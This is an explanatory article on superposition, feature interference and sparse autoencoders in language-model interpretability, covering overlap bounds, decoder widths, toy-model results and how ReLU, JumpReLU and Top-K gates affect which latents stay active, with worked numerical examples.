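# Feature interference and superposition in sparse autoencoders

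## Superposition, interference and the sparse autoencoder

Superposition occurs when a neural network layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog". In the simplest account, each feature has its own direction in the layer's activation space, and some of those directions have to overlap when features outnumber dimensions. Researchers call the resulting effect of features on one another interference. To try to recover the separate features, they train a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network, on the first network's activations. They use the results to monitor models, steer them and trace how they arrive at an output, so it matters whether the recovered features are the ones the model actually has.

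The idea goes back to work on vision. Olshausen and Field's *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) modelled cells in the visual cortex with a code that has more elements than its input has effective dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed superposition arising in small trained networks. Soon afterwards, Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* recovered known features from artificial data and described a first, inconclusive attempt on a small language model. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues) used sparse autoencoders to find directions in language models that people could interpret.

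### Features as directions

For each input, a layer produces a list of m numbers. That list is the activation vector h, a point in a space of m dimensions. Suppose the layer represents d features, that feature i has the value fᵢ on this input (zero if the property is absent), and that its direction is the vector wᵢ. Then

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d.

The values are sparse, meaning nearly all of them are zero on any one input. For example, most sentences aren't in French and don't mention a dog, so the values for those features are usually zero.

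The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real networks work roughly like this. Elhage and colleagues stress that a feature can be a very complicated function of the input, and that only the last step, from feature values to activation vector, has to be linear. Some concepts may not fit the hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions rather than one direction. That reading is contested, since a circle can also arise from ordinary one-directional features that tend to occur together.

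The term "feature" also has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and did not commit firmly to any. This is not a problem in experiments on artificial data, where the experimenter chooses the true features, but nobody has a list of the true features of a trained language model.

### Overlap, and neurons that respond to several things

Two directions are orthogonal when their dot product is zero, and a space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually orthogonal directions. Any further direction must overlap at least one of the others. Overlap alone is easy to produce, since even a plane contains any number of directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets two conditions for saying that a set of features is in superposition. Every feature must have a non-zero dot product with at least one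 other in the set, and a single decoder must be able to recover all their values from h to within a stated tolerance. The paper measures recovery by R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the feature. Perfect recovery gives an R² of 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. Two overlapping directions in a layer with many dimensions can also meet these conditions, but the interesting case is a recoverable set of more than m features.

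Superposition is different from polysemanticity, in which a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron does not prove superposition, because a neuron can be polysemantic even when no features overlap. Shi and colleagues give the simplest case. Two features lie along the axes of a two-neuron layer, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron carries one of them. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), each neuron responds to both features because the directions no longer line up with the axes. The dot product of the directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and rotating them back restores the original arrangement with nothing lost.

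Bricken and colleagues found another reason a neuron may respond to more than one feature. One on/off neuron might have to represent four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A, B, C and D, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires on A alone, the best achievable prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on A or B, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training will favour the ambiguous neuron. A test for superposition therefore has to use the feature directions, whose angles to one another don't change under rotation, rather than the behaviour of individual neurons.

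### Signal and cross-talk

The usual way to read one feature from an activation is to take the dot product of h with some readout direction vᵢ. Substituting the sum above gives

vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ) fᵢ + Σ (vᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ, with the sum over all j other than i.

The first term is the signal, and the sum is cross-talk, the part of the reading that comes from other active features. Real activations also include a residual for whatever the feature model leaves out. Another feature contributes cross-talk only if it is active and its direction overlaps with vᵢ. Sparsity therefore makes superposition tolerable, because features that are inactive on an input add no cross-talk to it. Choosing vᵢ carefully can reduce some overlaps, but with more features than dimensions, no set of linear readouts can eliminate them all.

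Cross-talk isn't always harmful. When two features tend to appear together, a leak from one to the other often shifts the reading in the right direction. Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders to compress records of which words occur together in Wikipedia text, and found that "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas".

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work out the smallest possible case in full, showing how much depends on the readout. The layer has one dimension and two features. Each feature is independently on (value 1) with probability p and off (value 0) otherwise. The first has direction +1 and the second −1, so h = f₁ − f₂.

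The readout uses a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. It reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

| Active features | h | Reading of first | Reading of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| second only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong. When both features fire they cancel, and the activation is the same as if neither had. This happens with probability p² and gives each feature a squared error of 1. The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so R² = 1 − p/(1 − p). This is 0.89 for p = 0.1 and 0.99 for p = 0.01, so two rare features fit in one dimension with hardly any loss.

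A linear readout does far worse. The covariance of f₁ with h is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the squared correlation between f₁ and h, the best R² a linear prediction can reach, is one half however rare the features are. Half of the variance in h comes from the other feature, and a linear prediction cannot ignore negative values of h. Researchers fit linear predictors, called linear probes, to activations to test whether a model represents some property. A mediocre probe score is therefore weak evidence that the property is missing.

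Sharing the dimension gives a total expected error of 2p². Giving the whole dimension to the first feature and always reading the second as 0 gives an error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. Shi and colleagues note that one could instead guess the average of the dropped feature, which lowers the error to p(1 − p). Sharing with the ReLU readout then has the lower error only when p is below one third. Sparse features are well below both thresholds, and Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks learned such opposed pairs.

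### How a sparse autoencoder works

So far the directions have been given, but in a trained model they are unknown, and the autoencoder has to estimate them from a large sample of activation vectors. The basic autoencoder has four parts.

The encoder is a linear map. It multiplies h by a matrix U and adds a bias b, which yields one number, the score, for each hidden unit: s = Uh + b. A gate then turns the scores into a sparse code z. In the original design the gate is a ReLU, so z = ReLU(s); others include Top-K, which keeps only the k highest scores. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum, ĥ = Dz + c, where c is a constant offset and each column of D is a direction in the space of h. Finally there is the loss that training minimises,

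‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first part is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the L1 penalty, the total activity in the code multiplied by a coefficient λ. With more hidden units than dimensions, many different codes rebuild the same vector, and without the penalty there would be little reason to prefer one over another. Cunningham and colleagues fix the decoder directions at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every value in the code and doubling every direction.

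The autoencoder's hidden units are called latents, a usage that partly follows *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a release of more than 400 open autoencoders from Google DeepMind. Earlier papers used "feature" both for what the model represents and for what the autoencoder learns. That assumes the two match, which is the main question, so a latent is better described as a candidate for a feature. The set of decoder directions is called the dictionary, and its width is the number of directions.

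The one-dimensional readout above has this form, with two latents whose encoder weights are +1 and −1. A slightly larger example shows the whole pass. The layer has two dimensions, the dictionary has three latents, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, as Cunningham and colleagues do. Every bias is −0.5, c is zero and λ is 0.1. Suppose the three directions are exactly right and only the first feature is active, with value 2, so h = (2, 0).

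| Latent | Direction | Dot product with h | Score | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.6 | −2.1 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the negative cross-talk on latent 3. The positive cross-talk on latent 2 is still positive after the bias is added, so latent 2 is active even though its feature is absent. The decoder returns 1.5 × (1, 0) + 0.7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.92, 0.56). The reconstruction loss is 0.32, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.22, and the total is 0.54.

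Lowering the bias of latent 2 to −1.2 reduces its score to 0, changes the reconstruction to (1.5, 0), and cuts the total loss to 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. Training on inputs like this one would therefore push the bias towards the right answer. But a threshold high enough to block cross-talk also blocks weak signals, so latent 2 is now inactive whenever its own feature appears alone with a value below 1.2.

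The penalty also shrinks the activations of active latents. When only latent 1 is active, the loss is (2 − z₁)² + 0.1z₁, which is lowest at z₁ = 1.95 rather than at the true value of 2. Shi and colleagues describe this shrinkage as a general fault of the L1 design.

The encoder is deliberately simple. Finding the sparsest code is computationally hard, and slower iterative methods approximate it better than this encoder does. But Bricken and colleagues worried that such methods might be too strong and recover features that the model's own layers, which are also linear maps followed by simple nonlinearities, could not use. The concern is reasonable, though Shi and colleagues note that later proponents of the argument left open whether it holds empirically.

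Two numbers, L0 and explained variance, usually describe the result. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. In the pass above, two latents were active but only one true feature was. Explained variance is R² for the whole activation, or 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared reconstruction error to the total variance of h. Neither measures how well the latents match the true features. In Conjecture's toy data, where the true features were known, autoencoders with too small an L1 penalty reconstructed the activations well and recovered the features badly.

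### Features, dimensions and latents

A model's developers can look up how many dimensions a layer has, and whoever trains the sparse autoencoder chooses the width of its dictionary. The number of true features is unknown except in artificial data. A dictionary wider than the layer may therefore still be too small to hold every feature, though people sometimes reason as if it must have room for them all.

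*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark built on artificial activations, deliberately uses different numbers of dimensions, features and latents. Its activations have 768 dimensions and contain 16,384 features, and the paper recommends a dictionary of 4,096 latents. This dictionary is more than five times as wide as the layer, but at most a quarter of the features can have their own latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this shortfall to imitate language models. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) had argued that autoencoders for such models are "almost certainly" narrower than the set of underlying features, and that a narrow dictionary blends features that occur together.

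Nobody has counted the features in a model, so the argument is an inference from what large dictionaries miss. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. L0 stayed below 300 and explained variance was at least 65%, but they still called their collection incomplete. A dictionary's width also doesn't show how many features it found. In the widest one, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves about 12 million in use. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 30 million latents in total, but they caution that many of these probably overlap.

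## How many features fit in a layer, and how much they overlap

When a layer has more features than dimensions, two lower bounds limit how small the overlaps between feature directions can be. How much a given overlap matters depends on how one reads the features and how many are active at once.

### Lower bounds on overlap

Take d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with d larger than m, and make them the columns of a matrix W. The matrix G = WᵀW contains all their dot products. Each diagonal entry is 1, so the eigenvalues of G add up to d. Since W has only m rows, at most m of those eigenvalues are non-zero. The squares of m numbers with a fixed total have the smallest sum when the numbers are equal, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least m(d/m)² = d²/m. That is also the sum of all the squared entries of G. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves

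Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m, with the sum over all ordered pairs of different directions.

There are d(d − 1) such pairs, and the largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average one. This gives the Welch bound:

largest |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))).

For five directions in a plane, the squared overlaps total at least 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, and the largest overlap is at least √(3/8), or about 0.61, which is the Welch bound. In a regular pentagon, each direction has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The squares add up to 1.5 per direction and 7.5 in all, the minimum possible. The largest overlap, 0.81, is above the Welch bound, but no other arrangement of five directions in the plane has a smaller one, because two of any five lines through a point lie within 36 degrees of each other. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) explain in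 *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that only an equiangular tight frame attains the Welch bound. In such a frame, the directions cover the space evenly and every pair overlaps by the same absolute amount.

SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, which gives a Welch bound of about 0.035, corresponding to an angle of 88 degrees. Adding more features would barely raise the bound, which never exceeds 1/√768, or 0.036. But the small overlaps add up, and an average direction's squared overlaps with all the others total at least 15,616/768, or about 20, compared with 1 for its squared overlap with itself.

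These bounds assume that one reads each feature along its own direction. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that the same floor applies to any linear readout, provided each readout is scaled so that its own feature comes through at full strength. Without this scaling, shrinking the readout would reduce the cross-talk, but it would also reduce the signal. For a given W, the best readout of feature i leaves a total squared overlap of 1/hᵢ − 1 with the other features, where hᵢ = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ is the feature's leverage. The leverage equals 1 when a readout can isolate the feature completely. The leverages always add up to m, so the average cross-talk is lowest when they are all equal.

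Random directions come very close to this floor. In seven random sets, Borobia and colleagues measured an average squared cross-talk of 1.0000 to 1.0005 times the floor, so being near it is no evidence that training found an efficient arrangement. All 40 trained matrices they examined, including 24 decoders of released sparse autoencoders, were further from the floor, at 1.0055 to 1.2018 times. When they trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised copy of a model, the ratio was only 1.0038 to 1.0065, which suggests that the excess comes from what the model learned. However, these are overlaps between latents, which equal the overlaps between the model's features only if the latents correctly represent those features.

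### Three directions at 120 degrees

The directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2) form an equiangular tight frame in the plane. Each pair has a dot product of −½, so the largest overlap in absolute value is ½, which equals the Welch bound for three directions in two dimensions. Suppose feature values are never negative and the readout of feature i is ReLU(wᵢ·h).

| Active features | Dot products with h | Readings |
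|---|---|---|
| first only, with value t | t, −t/2, −t/2 | t, 0, 0 |
| first and second, both with value t | t/2, t/2, −t | t/2, t/2, 0 |
| first with value 1, second with value 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| all three, with value t | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature fires, the ReLU removes all the cross-talk and the reading is exact at any strength. When all three fire equally, they cancel and h is the same as if none had fired, so no decoder can tell those two inputs apart, as Shi and colleagues point out.

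The ReLU readout fails in the third row, but a better decoder could recover the right values. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount c to all three values leaves h unchanged. The same h therefore fits (1 + c, 0.4 + c, c) for any c that keeps all three values non-negative. A decoder that chooses the values with the smallest total correctly gets c = 0. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with red, green and blue as the three features. A dark red and a pale salmon land on the same point of the plane, but if at most two of the three primaries can be present, each point stands for only one colour.

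### Linear and sparse decoders

Let k be the number of features active on an input, which can differ from the k of a Top-K gate. Suppose 25 features are active, each with value 1, and each overlaps the readout of one absent feature by 0.035. If the overlaps all have the same sign, they add up to 0.88, which is close to the value of an active feature. If the signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is √25 × 0.035, or about 0.18. Overlaps shrink roughly as 1/√m, where m is the layer's width, so the width must grow as k² to keep the worst case small but only as k to keep the typical case small.

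Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that no choice of linear readout avoids the worst case. They allow any feature directions and any separately chosen readout directions, but require every reading to be within ε of the true value on every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. They prove that a width of order k² log d is enough by drawing random directions and showing that all the overlaps are probably below ε/k, so k overlaps can't add up to more than ε.

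They also prove that a width m of order (k²/log k) log(d/k) is necessary if d is larger than 5k³/ε². The proof starts from the matrix of overlaps between readouts and features, which has rank at most m. A matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank, so if m is too small, some entry off the diagonal is large. The same holds within every sizeable subset of the features, so there are many large entries. A counting argument then finds one readout that overlaps substantially with 2k features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, and an input that activates those k features pushes the reading past ε.

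Sparse optimisation needs much less width. Its decoder picks, from all the feature values that would produce h, the set with the smallest total absolute value. Classical results in compressed sensing, the study of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, show that a width of order k log(d/k) is enough for this decoder to recover every input with k active features exactly. The decoder has to know the feature directions, and h must contain only the features. The directions must also satisfy restricted isometry, which roughly means that every small group of them is close to orthogonal. Random directions usually satisfy it when the layer is wide enough.

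A linear readout also needs less width if it is allowed to fail occasionally. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) assumes one fixed set of active features and random directions chosen independently of the feature values. A width of order k log d is then enough to keep every reading within ε of its true value with high probability.

| Decoder | Sufficient width | What it guarantees | Main assumptions |
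|---|---|---|---|
| one linear map | order k² log d | error below ε for every set of k features | values between −1 and 1, well-chosen directions |
| one linear map | order k log d | error below ε for a given set, with high probability | random directions, independent of the values |
| sparse optimisation | order k log(d/k) | exact values for every set of k features | known directions with restricted isometry, no noise |

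The first two rows give very different widths. For 25 active features out of 16,384, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula without noise gives about 3,000 dimensions. The random construction of Garg and colleagues gives about 120,000, which is more than the number of features, so it would be simpler to give each feature its own dimension. Both figures are sufficient widths derived from loose inequalities, so smaller layers may also work. But they show that a worst-case guarantee makes superposition worthwhile only when there are vastly more features than are active together.

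### What one linear map and a gate can read

The ReLU in a standard sparse autoencoder's encoder does not avoid the lower bound, which Garg and colleagues extend to features that are either on or off. If adding a bias and applying an increasing function such as ReLU separates "on" from "off" on every input with at most k active features, then a cut-off on the linear score would also separate them, so the width must still grow almost as k². This is compatible with the ReLU's success on two opposed features in one dimension, because that result concerned average error, and the ReLU still failed when both features fired.

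Vompa places Top-K encoders in the same category. That seems plausible, but the proof by Garg and colleagues doesn't extend to them without further work, because it relies on each latent having a fixed cut-off. In Top-K, the cut-off depends on the scores of the other latents.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues calculate exact limits for an encoder of the form ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x records which features are on. They count an output as correct if it is positive for exactly those features. In one example, an equiangular tight frame has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, and every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7. With three features on, the score of an absent feature before the bias is at most 3/7, and the score of a present one is at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so a cut-off between the two always works. With four on, both bounds are 4/7, and no cut-off works for every input. The worst-case limit is therefore three,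 though they also show an input with six active features for which the same frame gives the correct output.

The worst-case limit for such a frame is about half the inverse of the Welch bound. A frame of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, if one exists, would have a limit of 14. The limit grows with √m, but if features activate independently at random, suitable directions can handle on the order of m/log d active features with high probability. Language doesn't activate features independently, so neither figure transfers directly to a language model. An autoencoder that works on most text can still fail systematically on particular combinations of features.

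### Which arrangements training finds

The bounds describe what is possible, and in 2022 Elhage and colleagues studied what a trained network does in practice. Each input x was a list of artificial features. Each feature was zero with a set probability, which they called the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed x to h = Wx, with fewer dimensions than features, and rebuilt it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The loss was the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. For comparison, they trained the same network without the ReLU.

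The linear network always stored the m most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU network did the same when all the features were active all the time. As the features became sparser, it began to store additional ones, first placing the less important features in antipodal pairs (two features in exactly opposite directions). An antipodal pair has the largest possible overlap, so training was not minimising the quantity in the Welch bound. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes negative cross-talk, and with very sparse inputs most of the loss that depends on how the features are arranged comes from such cases.

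*Toy Models of Superposition* varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature in networks with two features and one dimension, training ten networks at each setting. The second feature was either ignored, stored opposite the first, or given the dimension to itself, and the changes between these outcomes were abrupt.

In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, they measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had:

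Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)², with the sum over all j including i.

This is 1 for a feature orthogonal to all the others and ½ for a member of an antipodal pair. The measured values clustered at certain fractions, including ⅔ for triangles like the one above, ⅖ for pentagons and ¾ for tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this clustering was partly specific to their toy model. Several outside researchers soon reproduced the basic results, and a group at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the phase diagram looked quite different with other activation functions.

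Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove how much superposition can reduce the loss in a similar network. They replace the ReLU with an odd power tᑫ, such as t³, and use features that are equally important, symmetric around zero and active with probability p. Storing features only in orthogonal directions reduces the loss by order pm compared with outputting zero. Overlapping directions can reduce it by order pmᑫ, provided there are more than mᑫ features. The power leaves a reading of 1 unchanged but shrinks cross-talk, from 0.1 to 0.001 when q is 3, so the network can store about mᑫ directions with overlaps of order 1/√m, close to the Welch bound.

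Their upper and lower bounds on the best possible loss match only when p is below about 1/mᑫ. At that sparsity, on average no more than about one stored feature is active at a time. For denser inputs, the best possible loss is unknown.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the ReLU experiment with 20 dimensions, equally important features and three random seeds per setting. The table shows the fraction of features that Bal classified as having their own dimension.

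| Sparsity | 40 features | 80 features | 160 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 and above | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The features in the top row can't each have a dimension to themselves, as the label suggests, because there are 40 features and only 20 dimensions. The paper's formula has ‖wᵢ‖² in the numerator instead of ‖wᵢ‖⁴, so a feature with half a dimension and a squared length of ½ also scores 1. A linear network that spreads 40 equally important features over 20 dimensions would produce such features. The table makes more sense as showing where the networks stop behaving like linear ones. Read this way, it agrees with the 2022 result that sparsity drives the change.

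The same correction applies to "diffuse sharing", a third regime that Bal reports for 160 features at a sparsity of 0.99. Each feature scored about 0.08 despite a squared length of 1.40. Multiplying the two gives about 0.11 of a dimension per feature, close to the available average of 20/160 = 0.125, so this looks like ordinary superposition in which each feature overlaps with many others.

Bal ran a control with 20 features and 20 dimensions, where no features need to overlap. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features appeared to be in superposition at a sparsity of 0.95, and about 82% at 0.99. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero. A feature that is active on 1% of inputs contributes to few updates, so the network takes longer to separate it from the others. Overlap between rare features can therefore result from unfinished training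 rather than a shortage of dimensions.

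## How Top-K selection makes features compete for rank

Each latent's score mixes the signal from its own feature with interference from other features, and a gate determines which latents stay active. Some gates treat each score separately, but Top-K keeps only the K highest scores on each input, so a latent can be turned off because other latents scored higher.

### Four gates applied to the same scores

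Suppose a dictionary has five latents and a training batch has two inputs. Input A contains features 1, 2 and 3, and input B contains only feature 1. Any positive score for a feature that is absent from the input is cross-talk.

| Gate | Latents 1 to 5 on input A | Latents 1 to 5 on input B |
|---|---|---|
| none (raw scores) | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.4, −0.5 | 0.7, 0.2, −0.3, 0.1, −0.6 |
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0 | 0.7, 0.2, 0, 0.1, 0 |
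| ReLU, every bias lowered by 0.5 | 2.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, every threshold at 0.5 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Top-K, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.2, 0, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Lowering the biases removes the cross-talk that the plain ReLU lets through, but also subtracts 0.5 from every activation that survives. As *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains, a ReLU has a single threshold that both determines whether a latent is active and sets the zero point for measuring its strength. Rescaling can't undo this subtraction, because multiplying by 1.2 brings latent 1 back to 3.0 on input A but leaves latent 2 at 0.84 instead of 1.2.

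The L1 penalty shrinks the surviving activations further. When a single latent is active, the penalty subtracts λ/2 from its activation regardless of its size, so weak features lose a larger share of their value.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) gives each latent its own learned threshold. A JumpReLU returns the score unchanged if it is above the threshold and zero otherwise. Raising the threshold of latent 3 to 1.0 would set it to zero on input A without changing any other latent. The sparsity penalty is λ times the number of active latents, so it doesn't depend on how strongly they are active.

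These thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in a threshold almost never changes the loss on a particular input, so the ordinary gradient is zero. The average loss over all inputs does change, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate its slope from inputs whose scores fall in a narrow window around the threshold. On those inputs, they compare how much the latent improves the reconstruction with the penalty λ for keeping it active. If the improvement is smaller than λ, the threshold rises.

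With JumpReLU, L0 results from training rather than being set directly, and it can miss even an explicit target. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the training target was 256, but adding noise to the scores cut L0 to 122 and 203 at the two noisiest settings.

Top-K avoids this problem by keeping the k highest scores on each input and setting the rest to zero. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced it for image data. Current versions also apply a ReLU, so at most k latents are active, and training needs only the reconstruction loss. Because the cut-off depends on the other scores, Top-K in the table sets latent 3 to zero on input A, where it scores 0.9, but keeps latent 2 on input B, where it scores 0.2. Rank interference occurs when Top-K zeroes a latent with a positive score because other latents score higher.

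*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k highest scores across a batch of n inputs. With two inputs and k = 2, those are 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7, so input A gets three active latents and input B gets one. Which latents stay active for an input therefore depends on the other inputs in its batch. If input B had scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1 instead, input A would keep only latent 1.

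That dependence would be inconvenient after training, so Bussmann and colleagues remove it. They take the smallest active value in each of many batches (0.7 in this batch), average those values, and use the result as a single threshold for all latents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the same procedure. A trained BatchTopK autoencoder therefore works as a JumpReLU autoencoder with one shared threshold. Its latents no longer compete at inference, but their competition during training shaped the encoder and the dictionary.

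### Why Gao and colleagues adopted Top-K

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) popularized Top-K autoencoders for language models. The OpenAI team wanted to compare autoencoders of many sizes, the largest with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations. Top-K let them set L0 directly instead of tuning an L1 coefficient for every size. It also reconstructed activations better than ReLU at the same L0, and the advantage grew with width.

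One experiment tested whether shrinkage explained the difference between ReLU and Top-K autoencoders. It froze the set of active latents on each input in trained autoencoders, then searched for the non-negative values that gave the best reconstruction. The ReLU activations went up on average, as expected if the L1 penalty had pushed them down, while the Top-K activations showed no such bias. Using the new values closed only part of the gap between the two types of autoencoder, so the rest probably comes from the selection of latents or from the dictionary.

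Gao and colleagues also expected Top-K to make latents easier to interpret, because it sets weak activations to zero. On GPT-2 small, they generated descriptions of latents from short patterns of tokens. The descriptions covered more than 1.5 times as large a share of the activations with Top-K as with ReLU, with only slightly lower precision. This is decent evidence that Top-K latents have fewer spurious activations, although such descriptions can capture only very simple patterns.

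Gao and colleagues also trained with one value of k and then used a different one. Keeping slightly more than k latents improved the reconstruction, which suggests that some latents just below the cut-off carried useful signal. Keeping many more made it substantially worse. A latent below the cut-off adds nothing to the reconstruction during training, so the reconstruction loss does not train its value on that input. They describe this as a kind of overfitting to k. Adding a second reconstruction loss with 4k active latents largely prevented it, but slightly worsened performance at k itself.

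A positive score below the Top-K cut-off may be signal or cross-talk, so it doesn't prove that Top-K has silenced a real feature. Telling the two apart requires an independent standard for when the latent should be active.

### Misses and false positives

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses concepts as the standard for judging latents. It defines a concept as a set of inputs that people group under one label, such as all sentences in French. A latent matches a concept if it is active on exactly the inputs in that set.

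They distinguish absolute activation from relative activation. ReLU is absolute, meaning that a latent's activity depends only on its own score. Top-K is relative because activity also depends on the scores of rival latents. For a given latent, let P be the set of inputs on which its score is positive, and let Q be the set on which it is active under Top-K. Every input in Q is also in P. The rank-interference region is what remains of P after removing Q:

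I = P \ Q.

The same definition works for a group of latents if P is the set of inputs on which all their scores are positive and Q is the set on which Top-K keeps them all.

Now take a concept C. A set of inputs can fail to match C in two ways: it can leave out inputs that belong to C (misses) or include inputs that don't (false positives). Write C Δ P for all the inputs on which C and P disagree, and η for the share of inputs in a set. Going from P to Q removes exactly the inputs in I. Those inside C become new misses, while those outside C were false positives and are now correct. Hence

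η(C Δ Q) = η(C Δ P) + η(C ∩ I) − η(I \ C).

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 inputs belong to the concept. The latent has a positive score on 90 of them and on 60 others, so it makes 10 + 60 = 70 errors without ranking. If Top-K sets it to zero on 20 inputs inside the concept and 50 outside, the total falls to 70 + 20 − 50 = 40 errors. The latent is now more accurate overall, but it misses 30 of the 100 inputs instead of 10. This would please someone who wants a clean description of the latent, but might not suit someone who uses it to detect dangerous requests.

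The identity holds for any concept and any scores, but only if ReLU and Top-K are applied to the same scores. Zhang and colleagues note that in practice, people train ReLU and Top-K autoencoders separately, and the two learn different encoders. The identity therefore doesn't show which trained autoencoder will match concepts better, so Zhang and colleagues test that experimentally.

### Regions with gaps

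A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, uᵢ·h + bᵢ = 0, where uᵢ is its row of encoder weights. This region is convex, so a latent that is active at two points is also active everywhere on the straight line between them. With Top-K selection, the region can have gaps, so a latent may be inactive at some points on the line between two points where it is active.

Zhang and colleagues show this with a single input dimension x, three latents and k = 2. The latents' scores are 1, x + 2 and −x + 2.

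| x | Score of latent 1 | Score of latent 2 | Score of latent 3 | Latents kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 and 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 and 2 |

Latent 1 always has a score of 1, so with a ReLU it would be active everywhere. Latent 2 outranks it when x is above −1, and latent 3 outranks it when x is below 1. When x is between −1 and 1, both outrank latent 1, so Top-K does not select it. This interval is latent 1's rank-interference region, apart from ties at the endpoints.

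Whether the gap is useful depends on the concept. Suppose x is spread evenly between −3 and 3. If the concept covers all inputs more than 1 from zero, the ReLU latent is wrong on a third of the inputs and the Top-K latent is never wrong. If the concept covers all inputs within 2 of zero, the ReLU latent is still wrong on a third, but Top-K doubles the error by silencing the latent on another third, where the ReLU latent is right.

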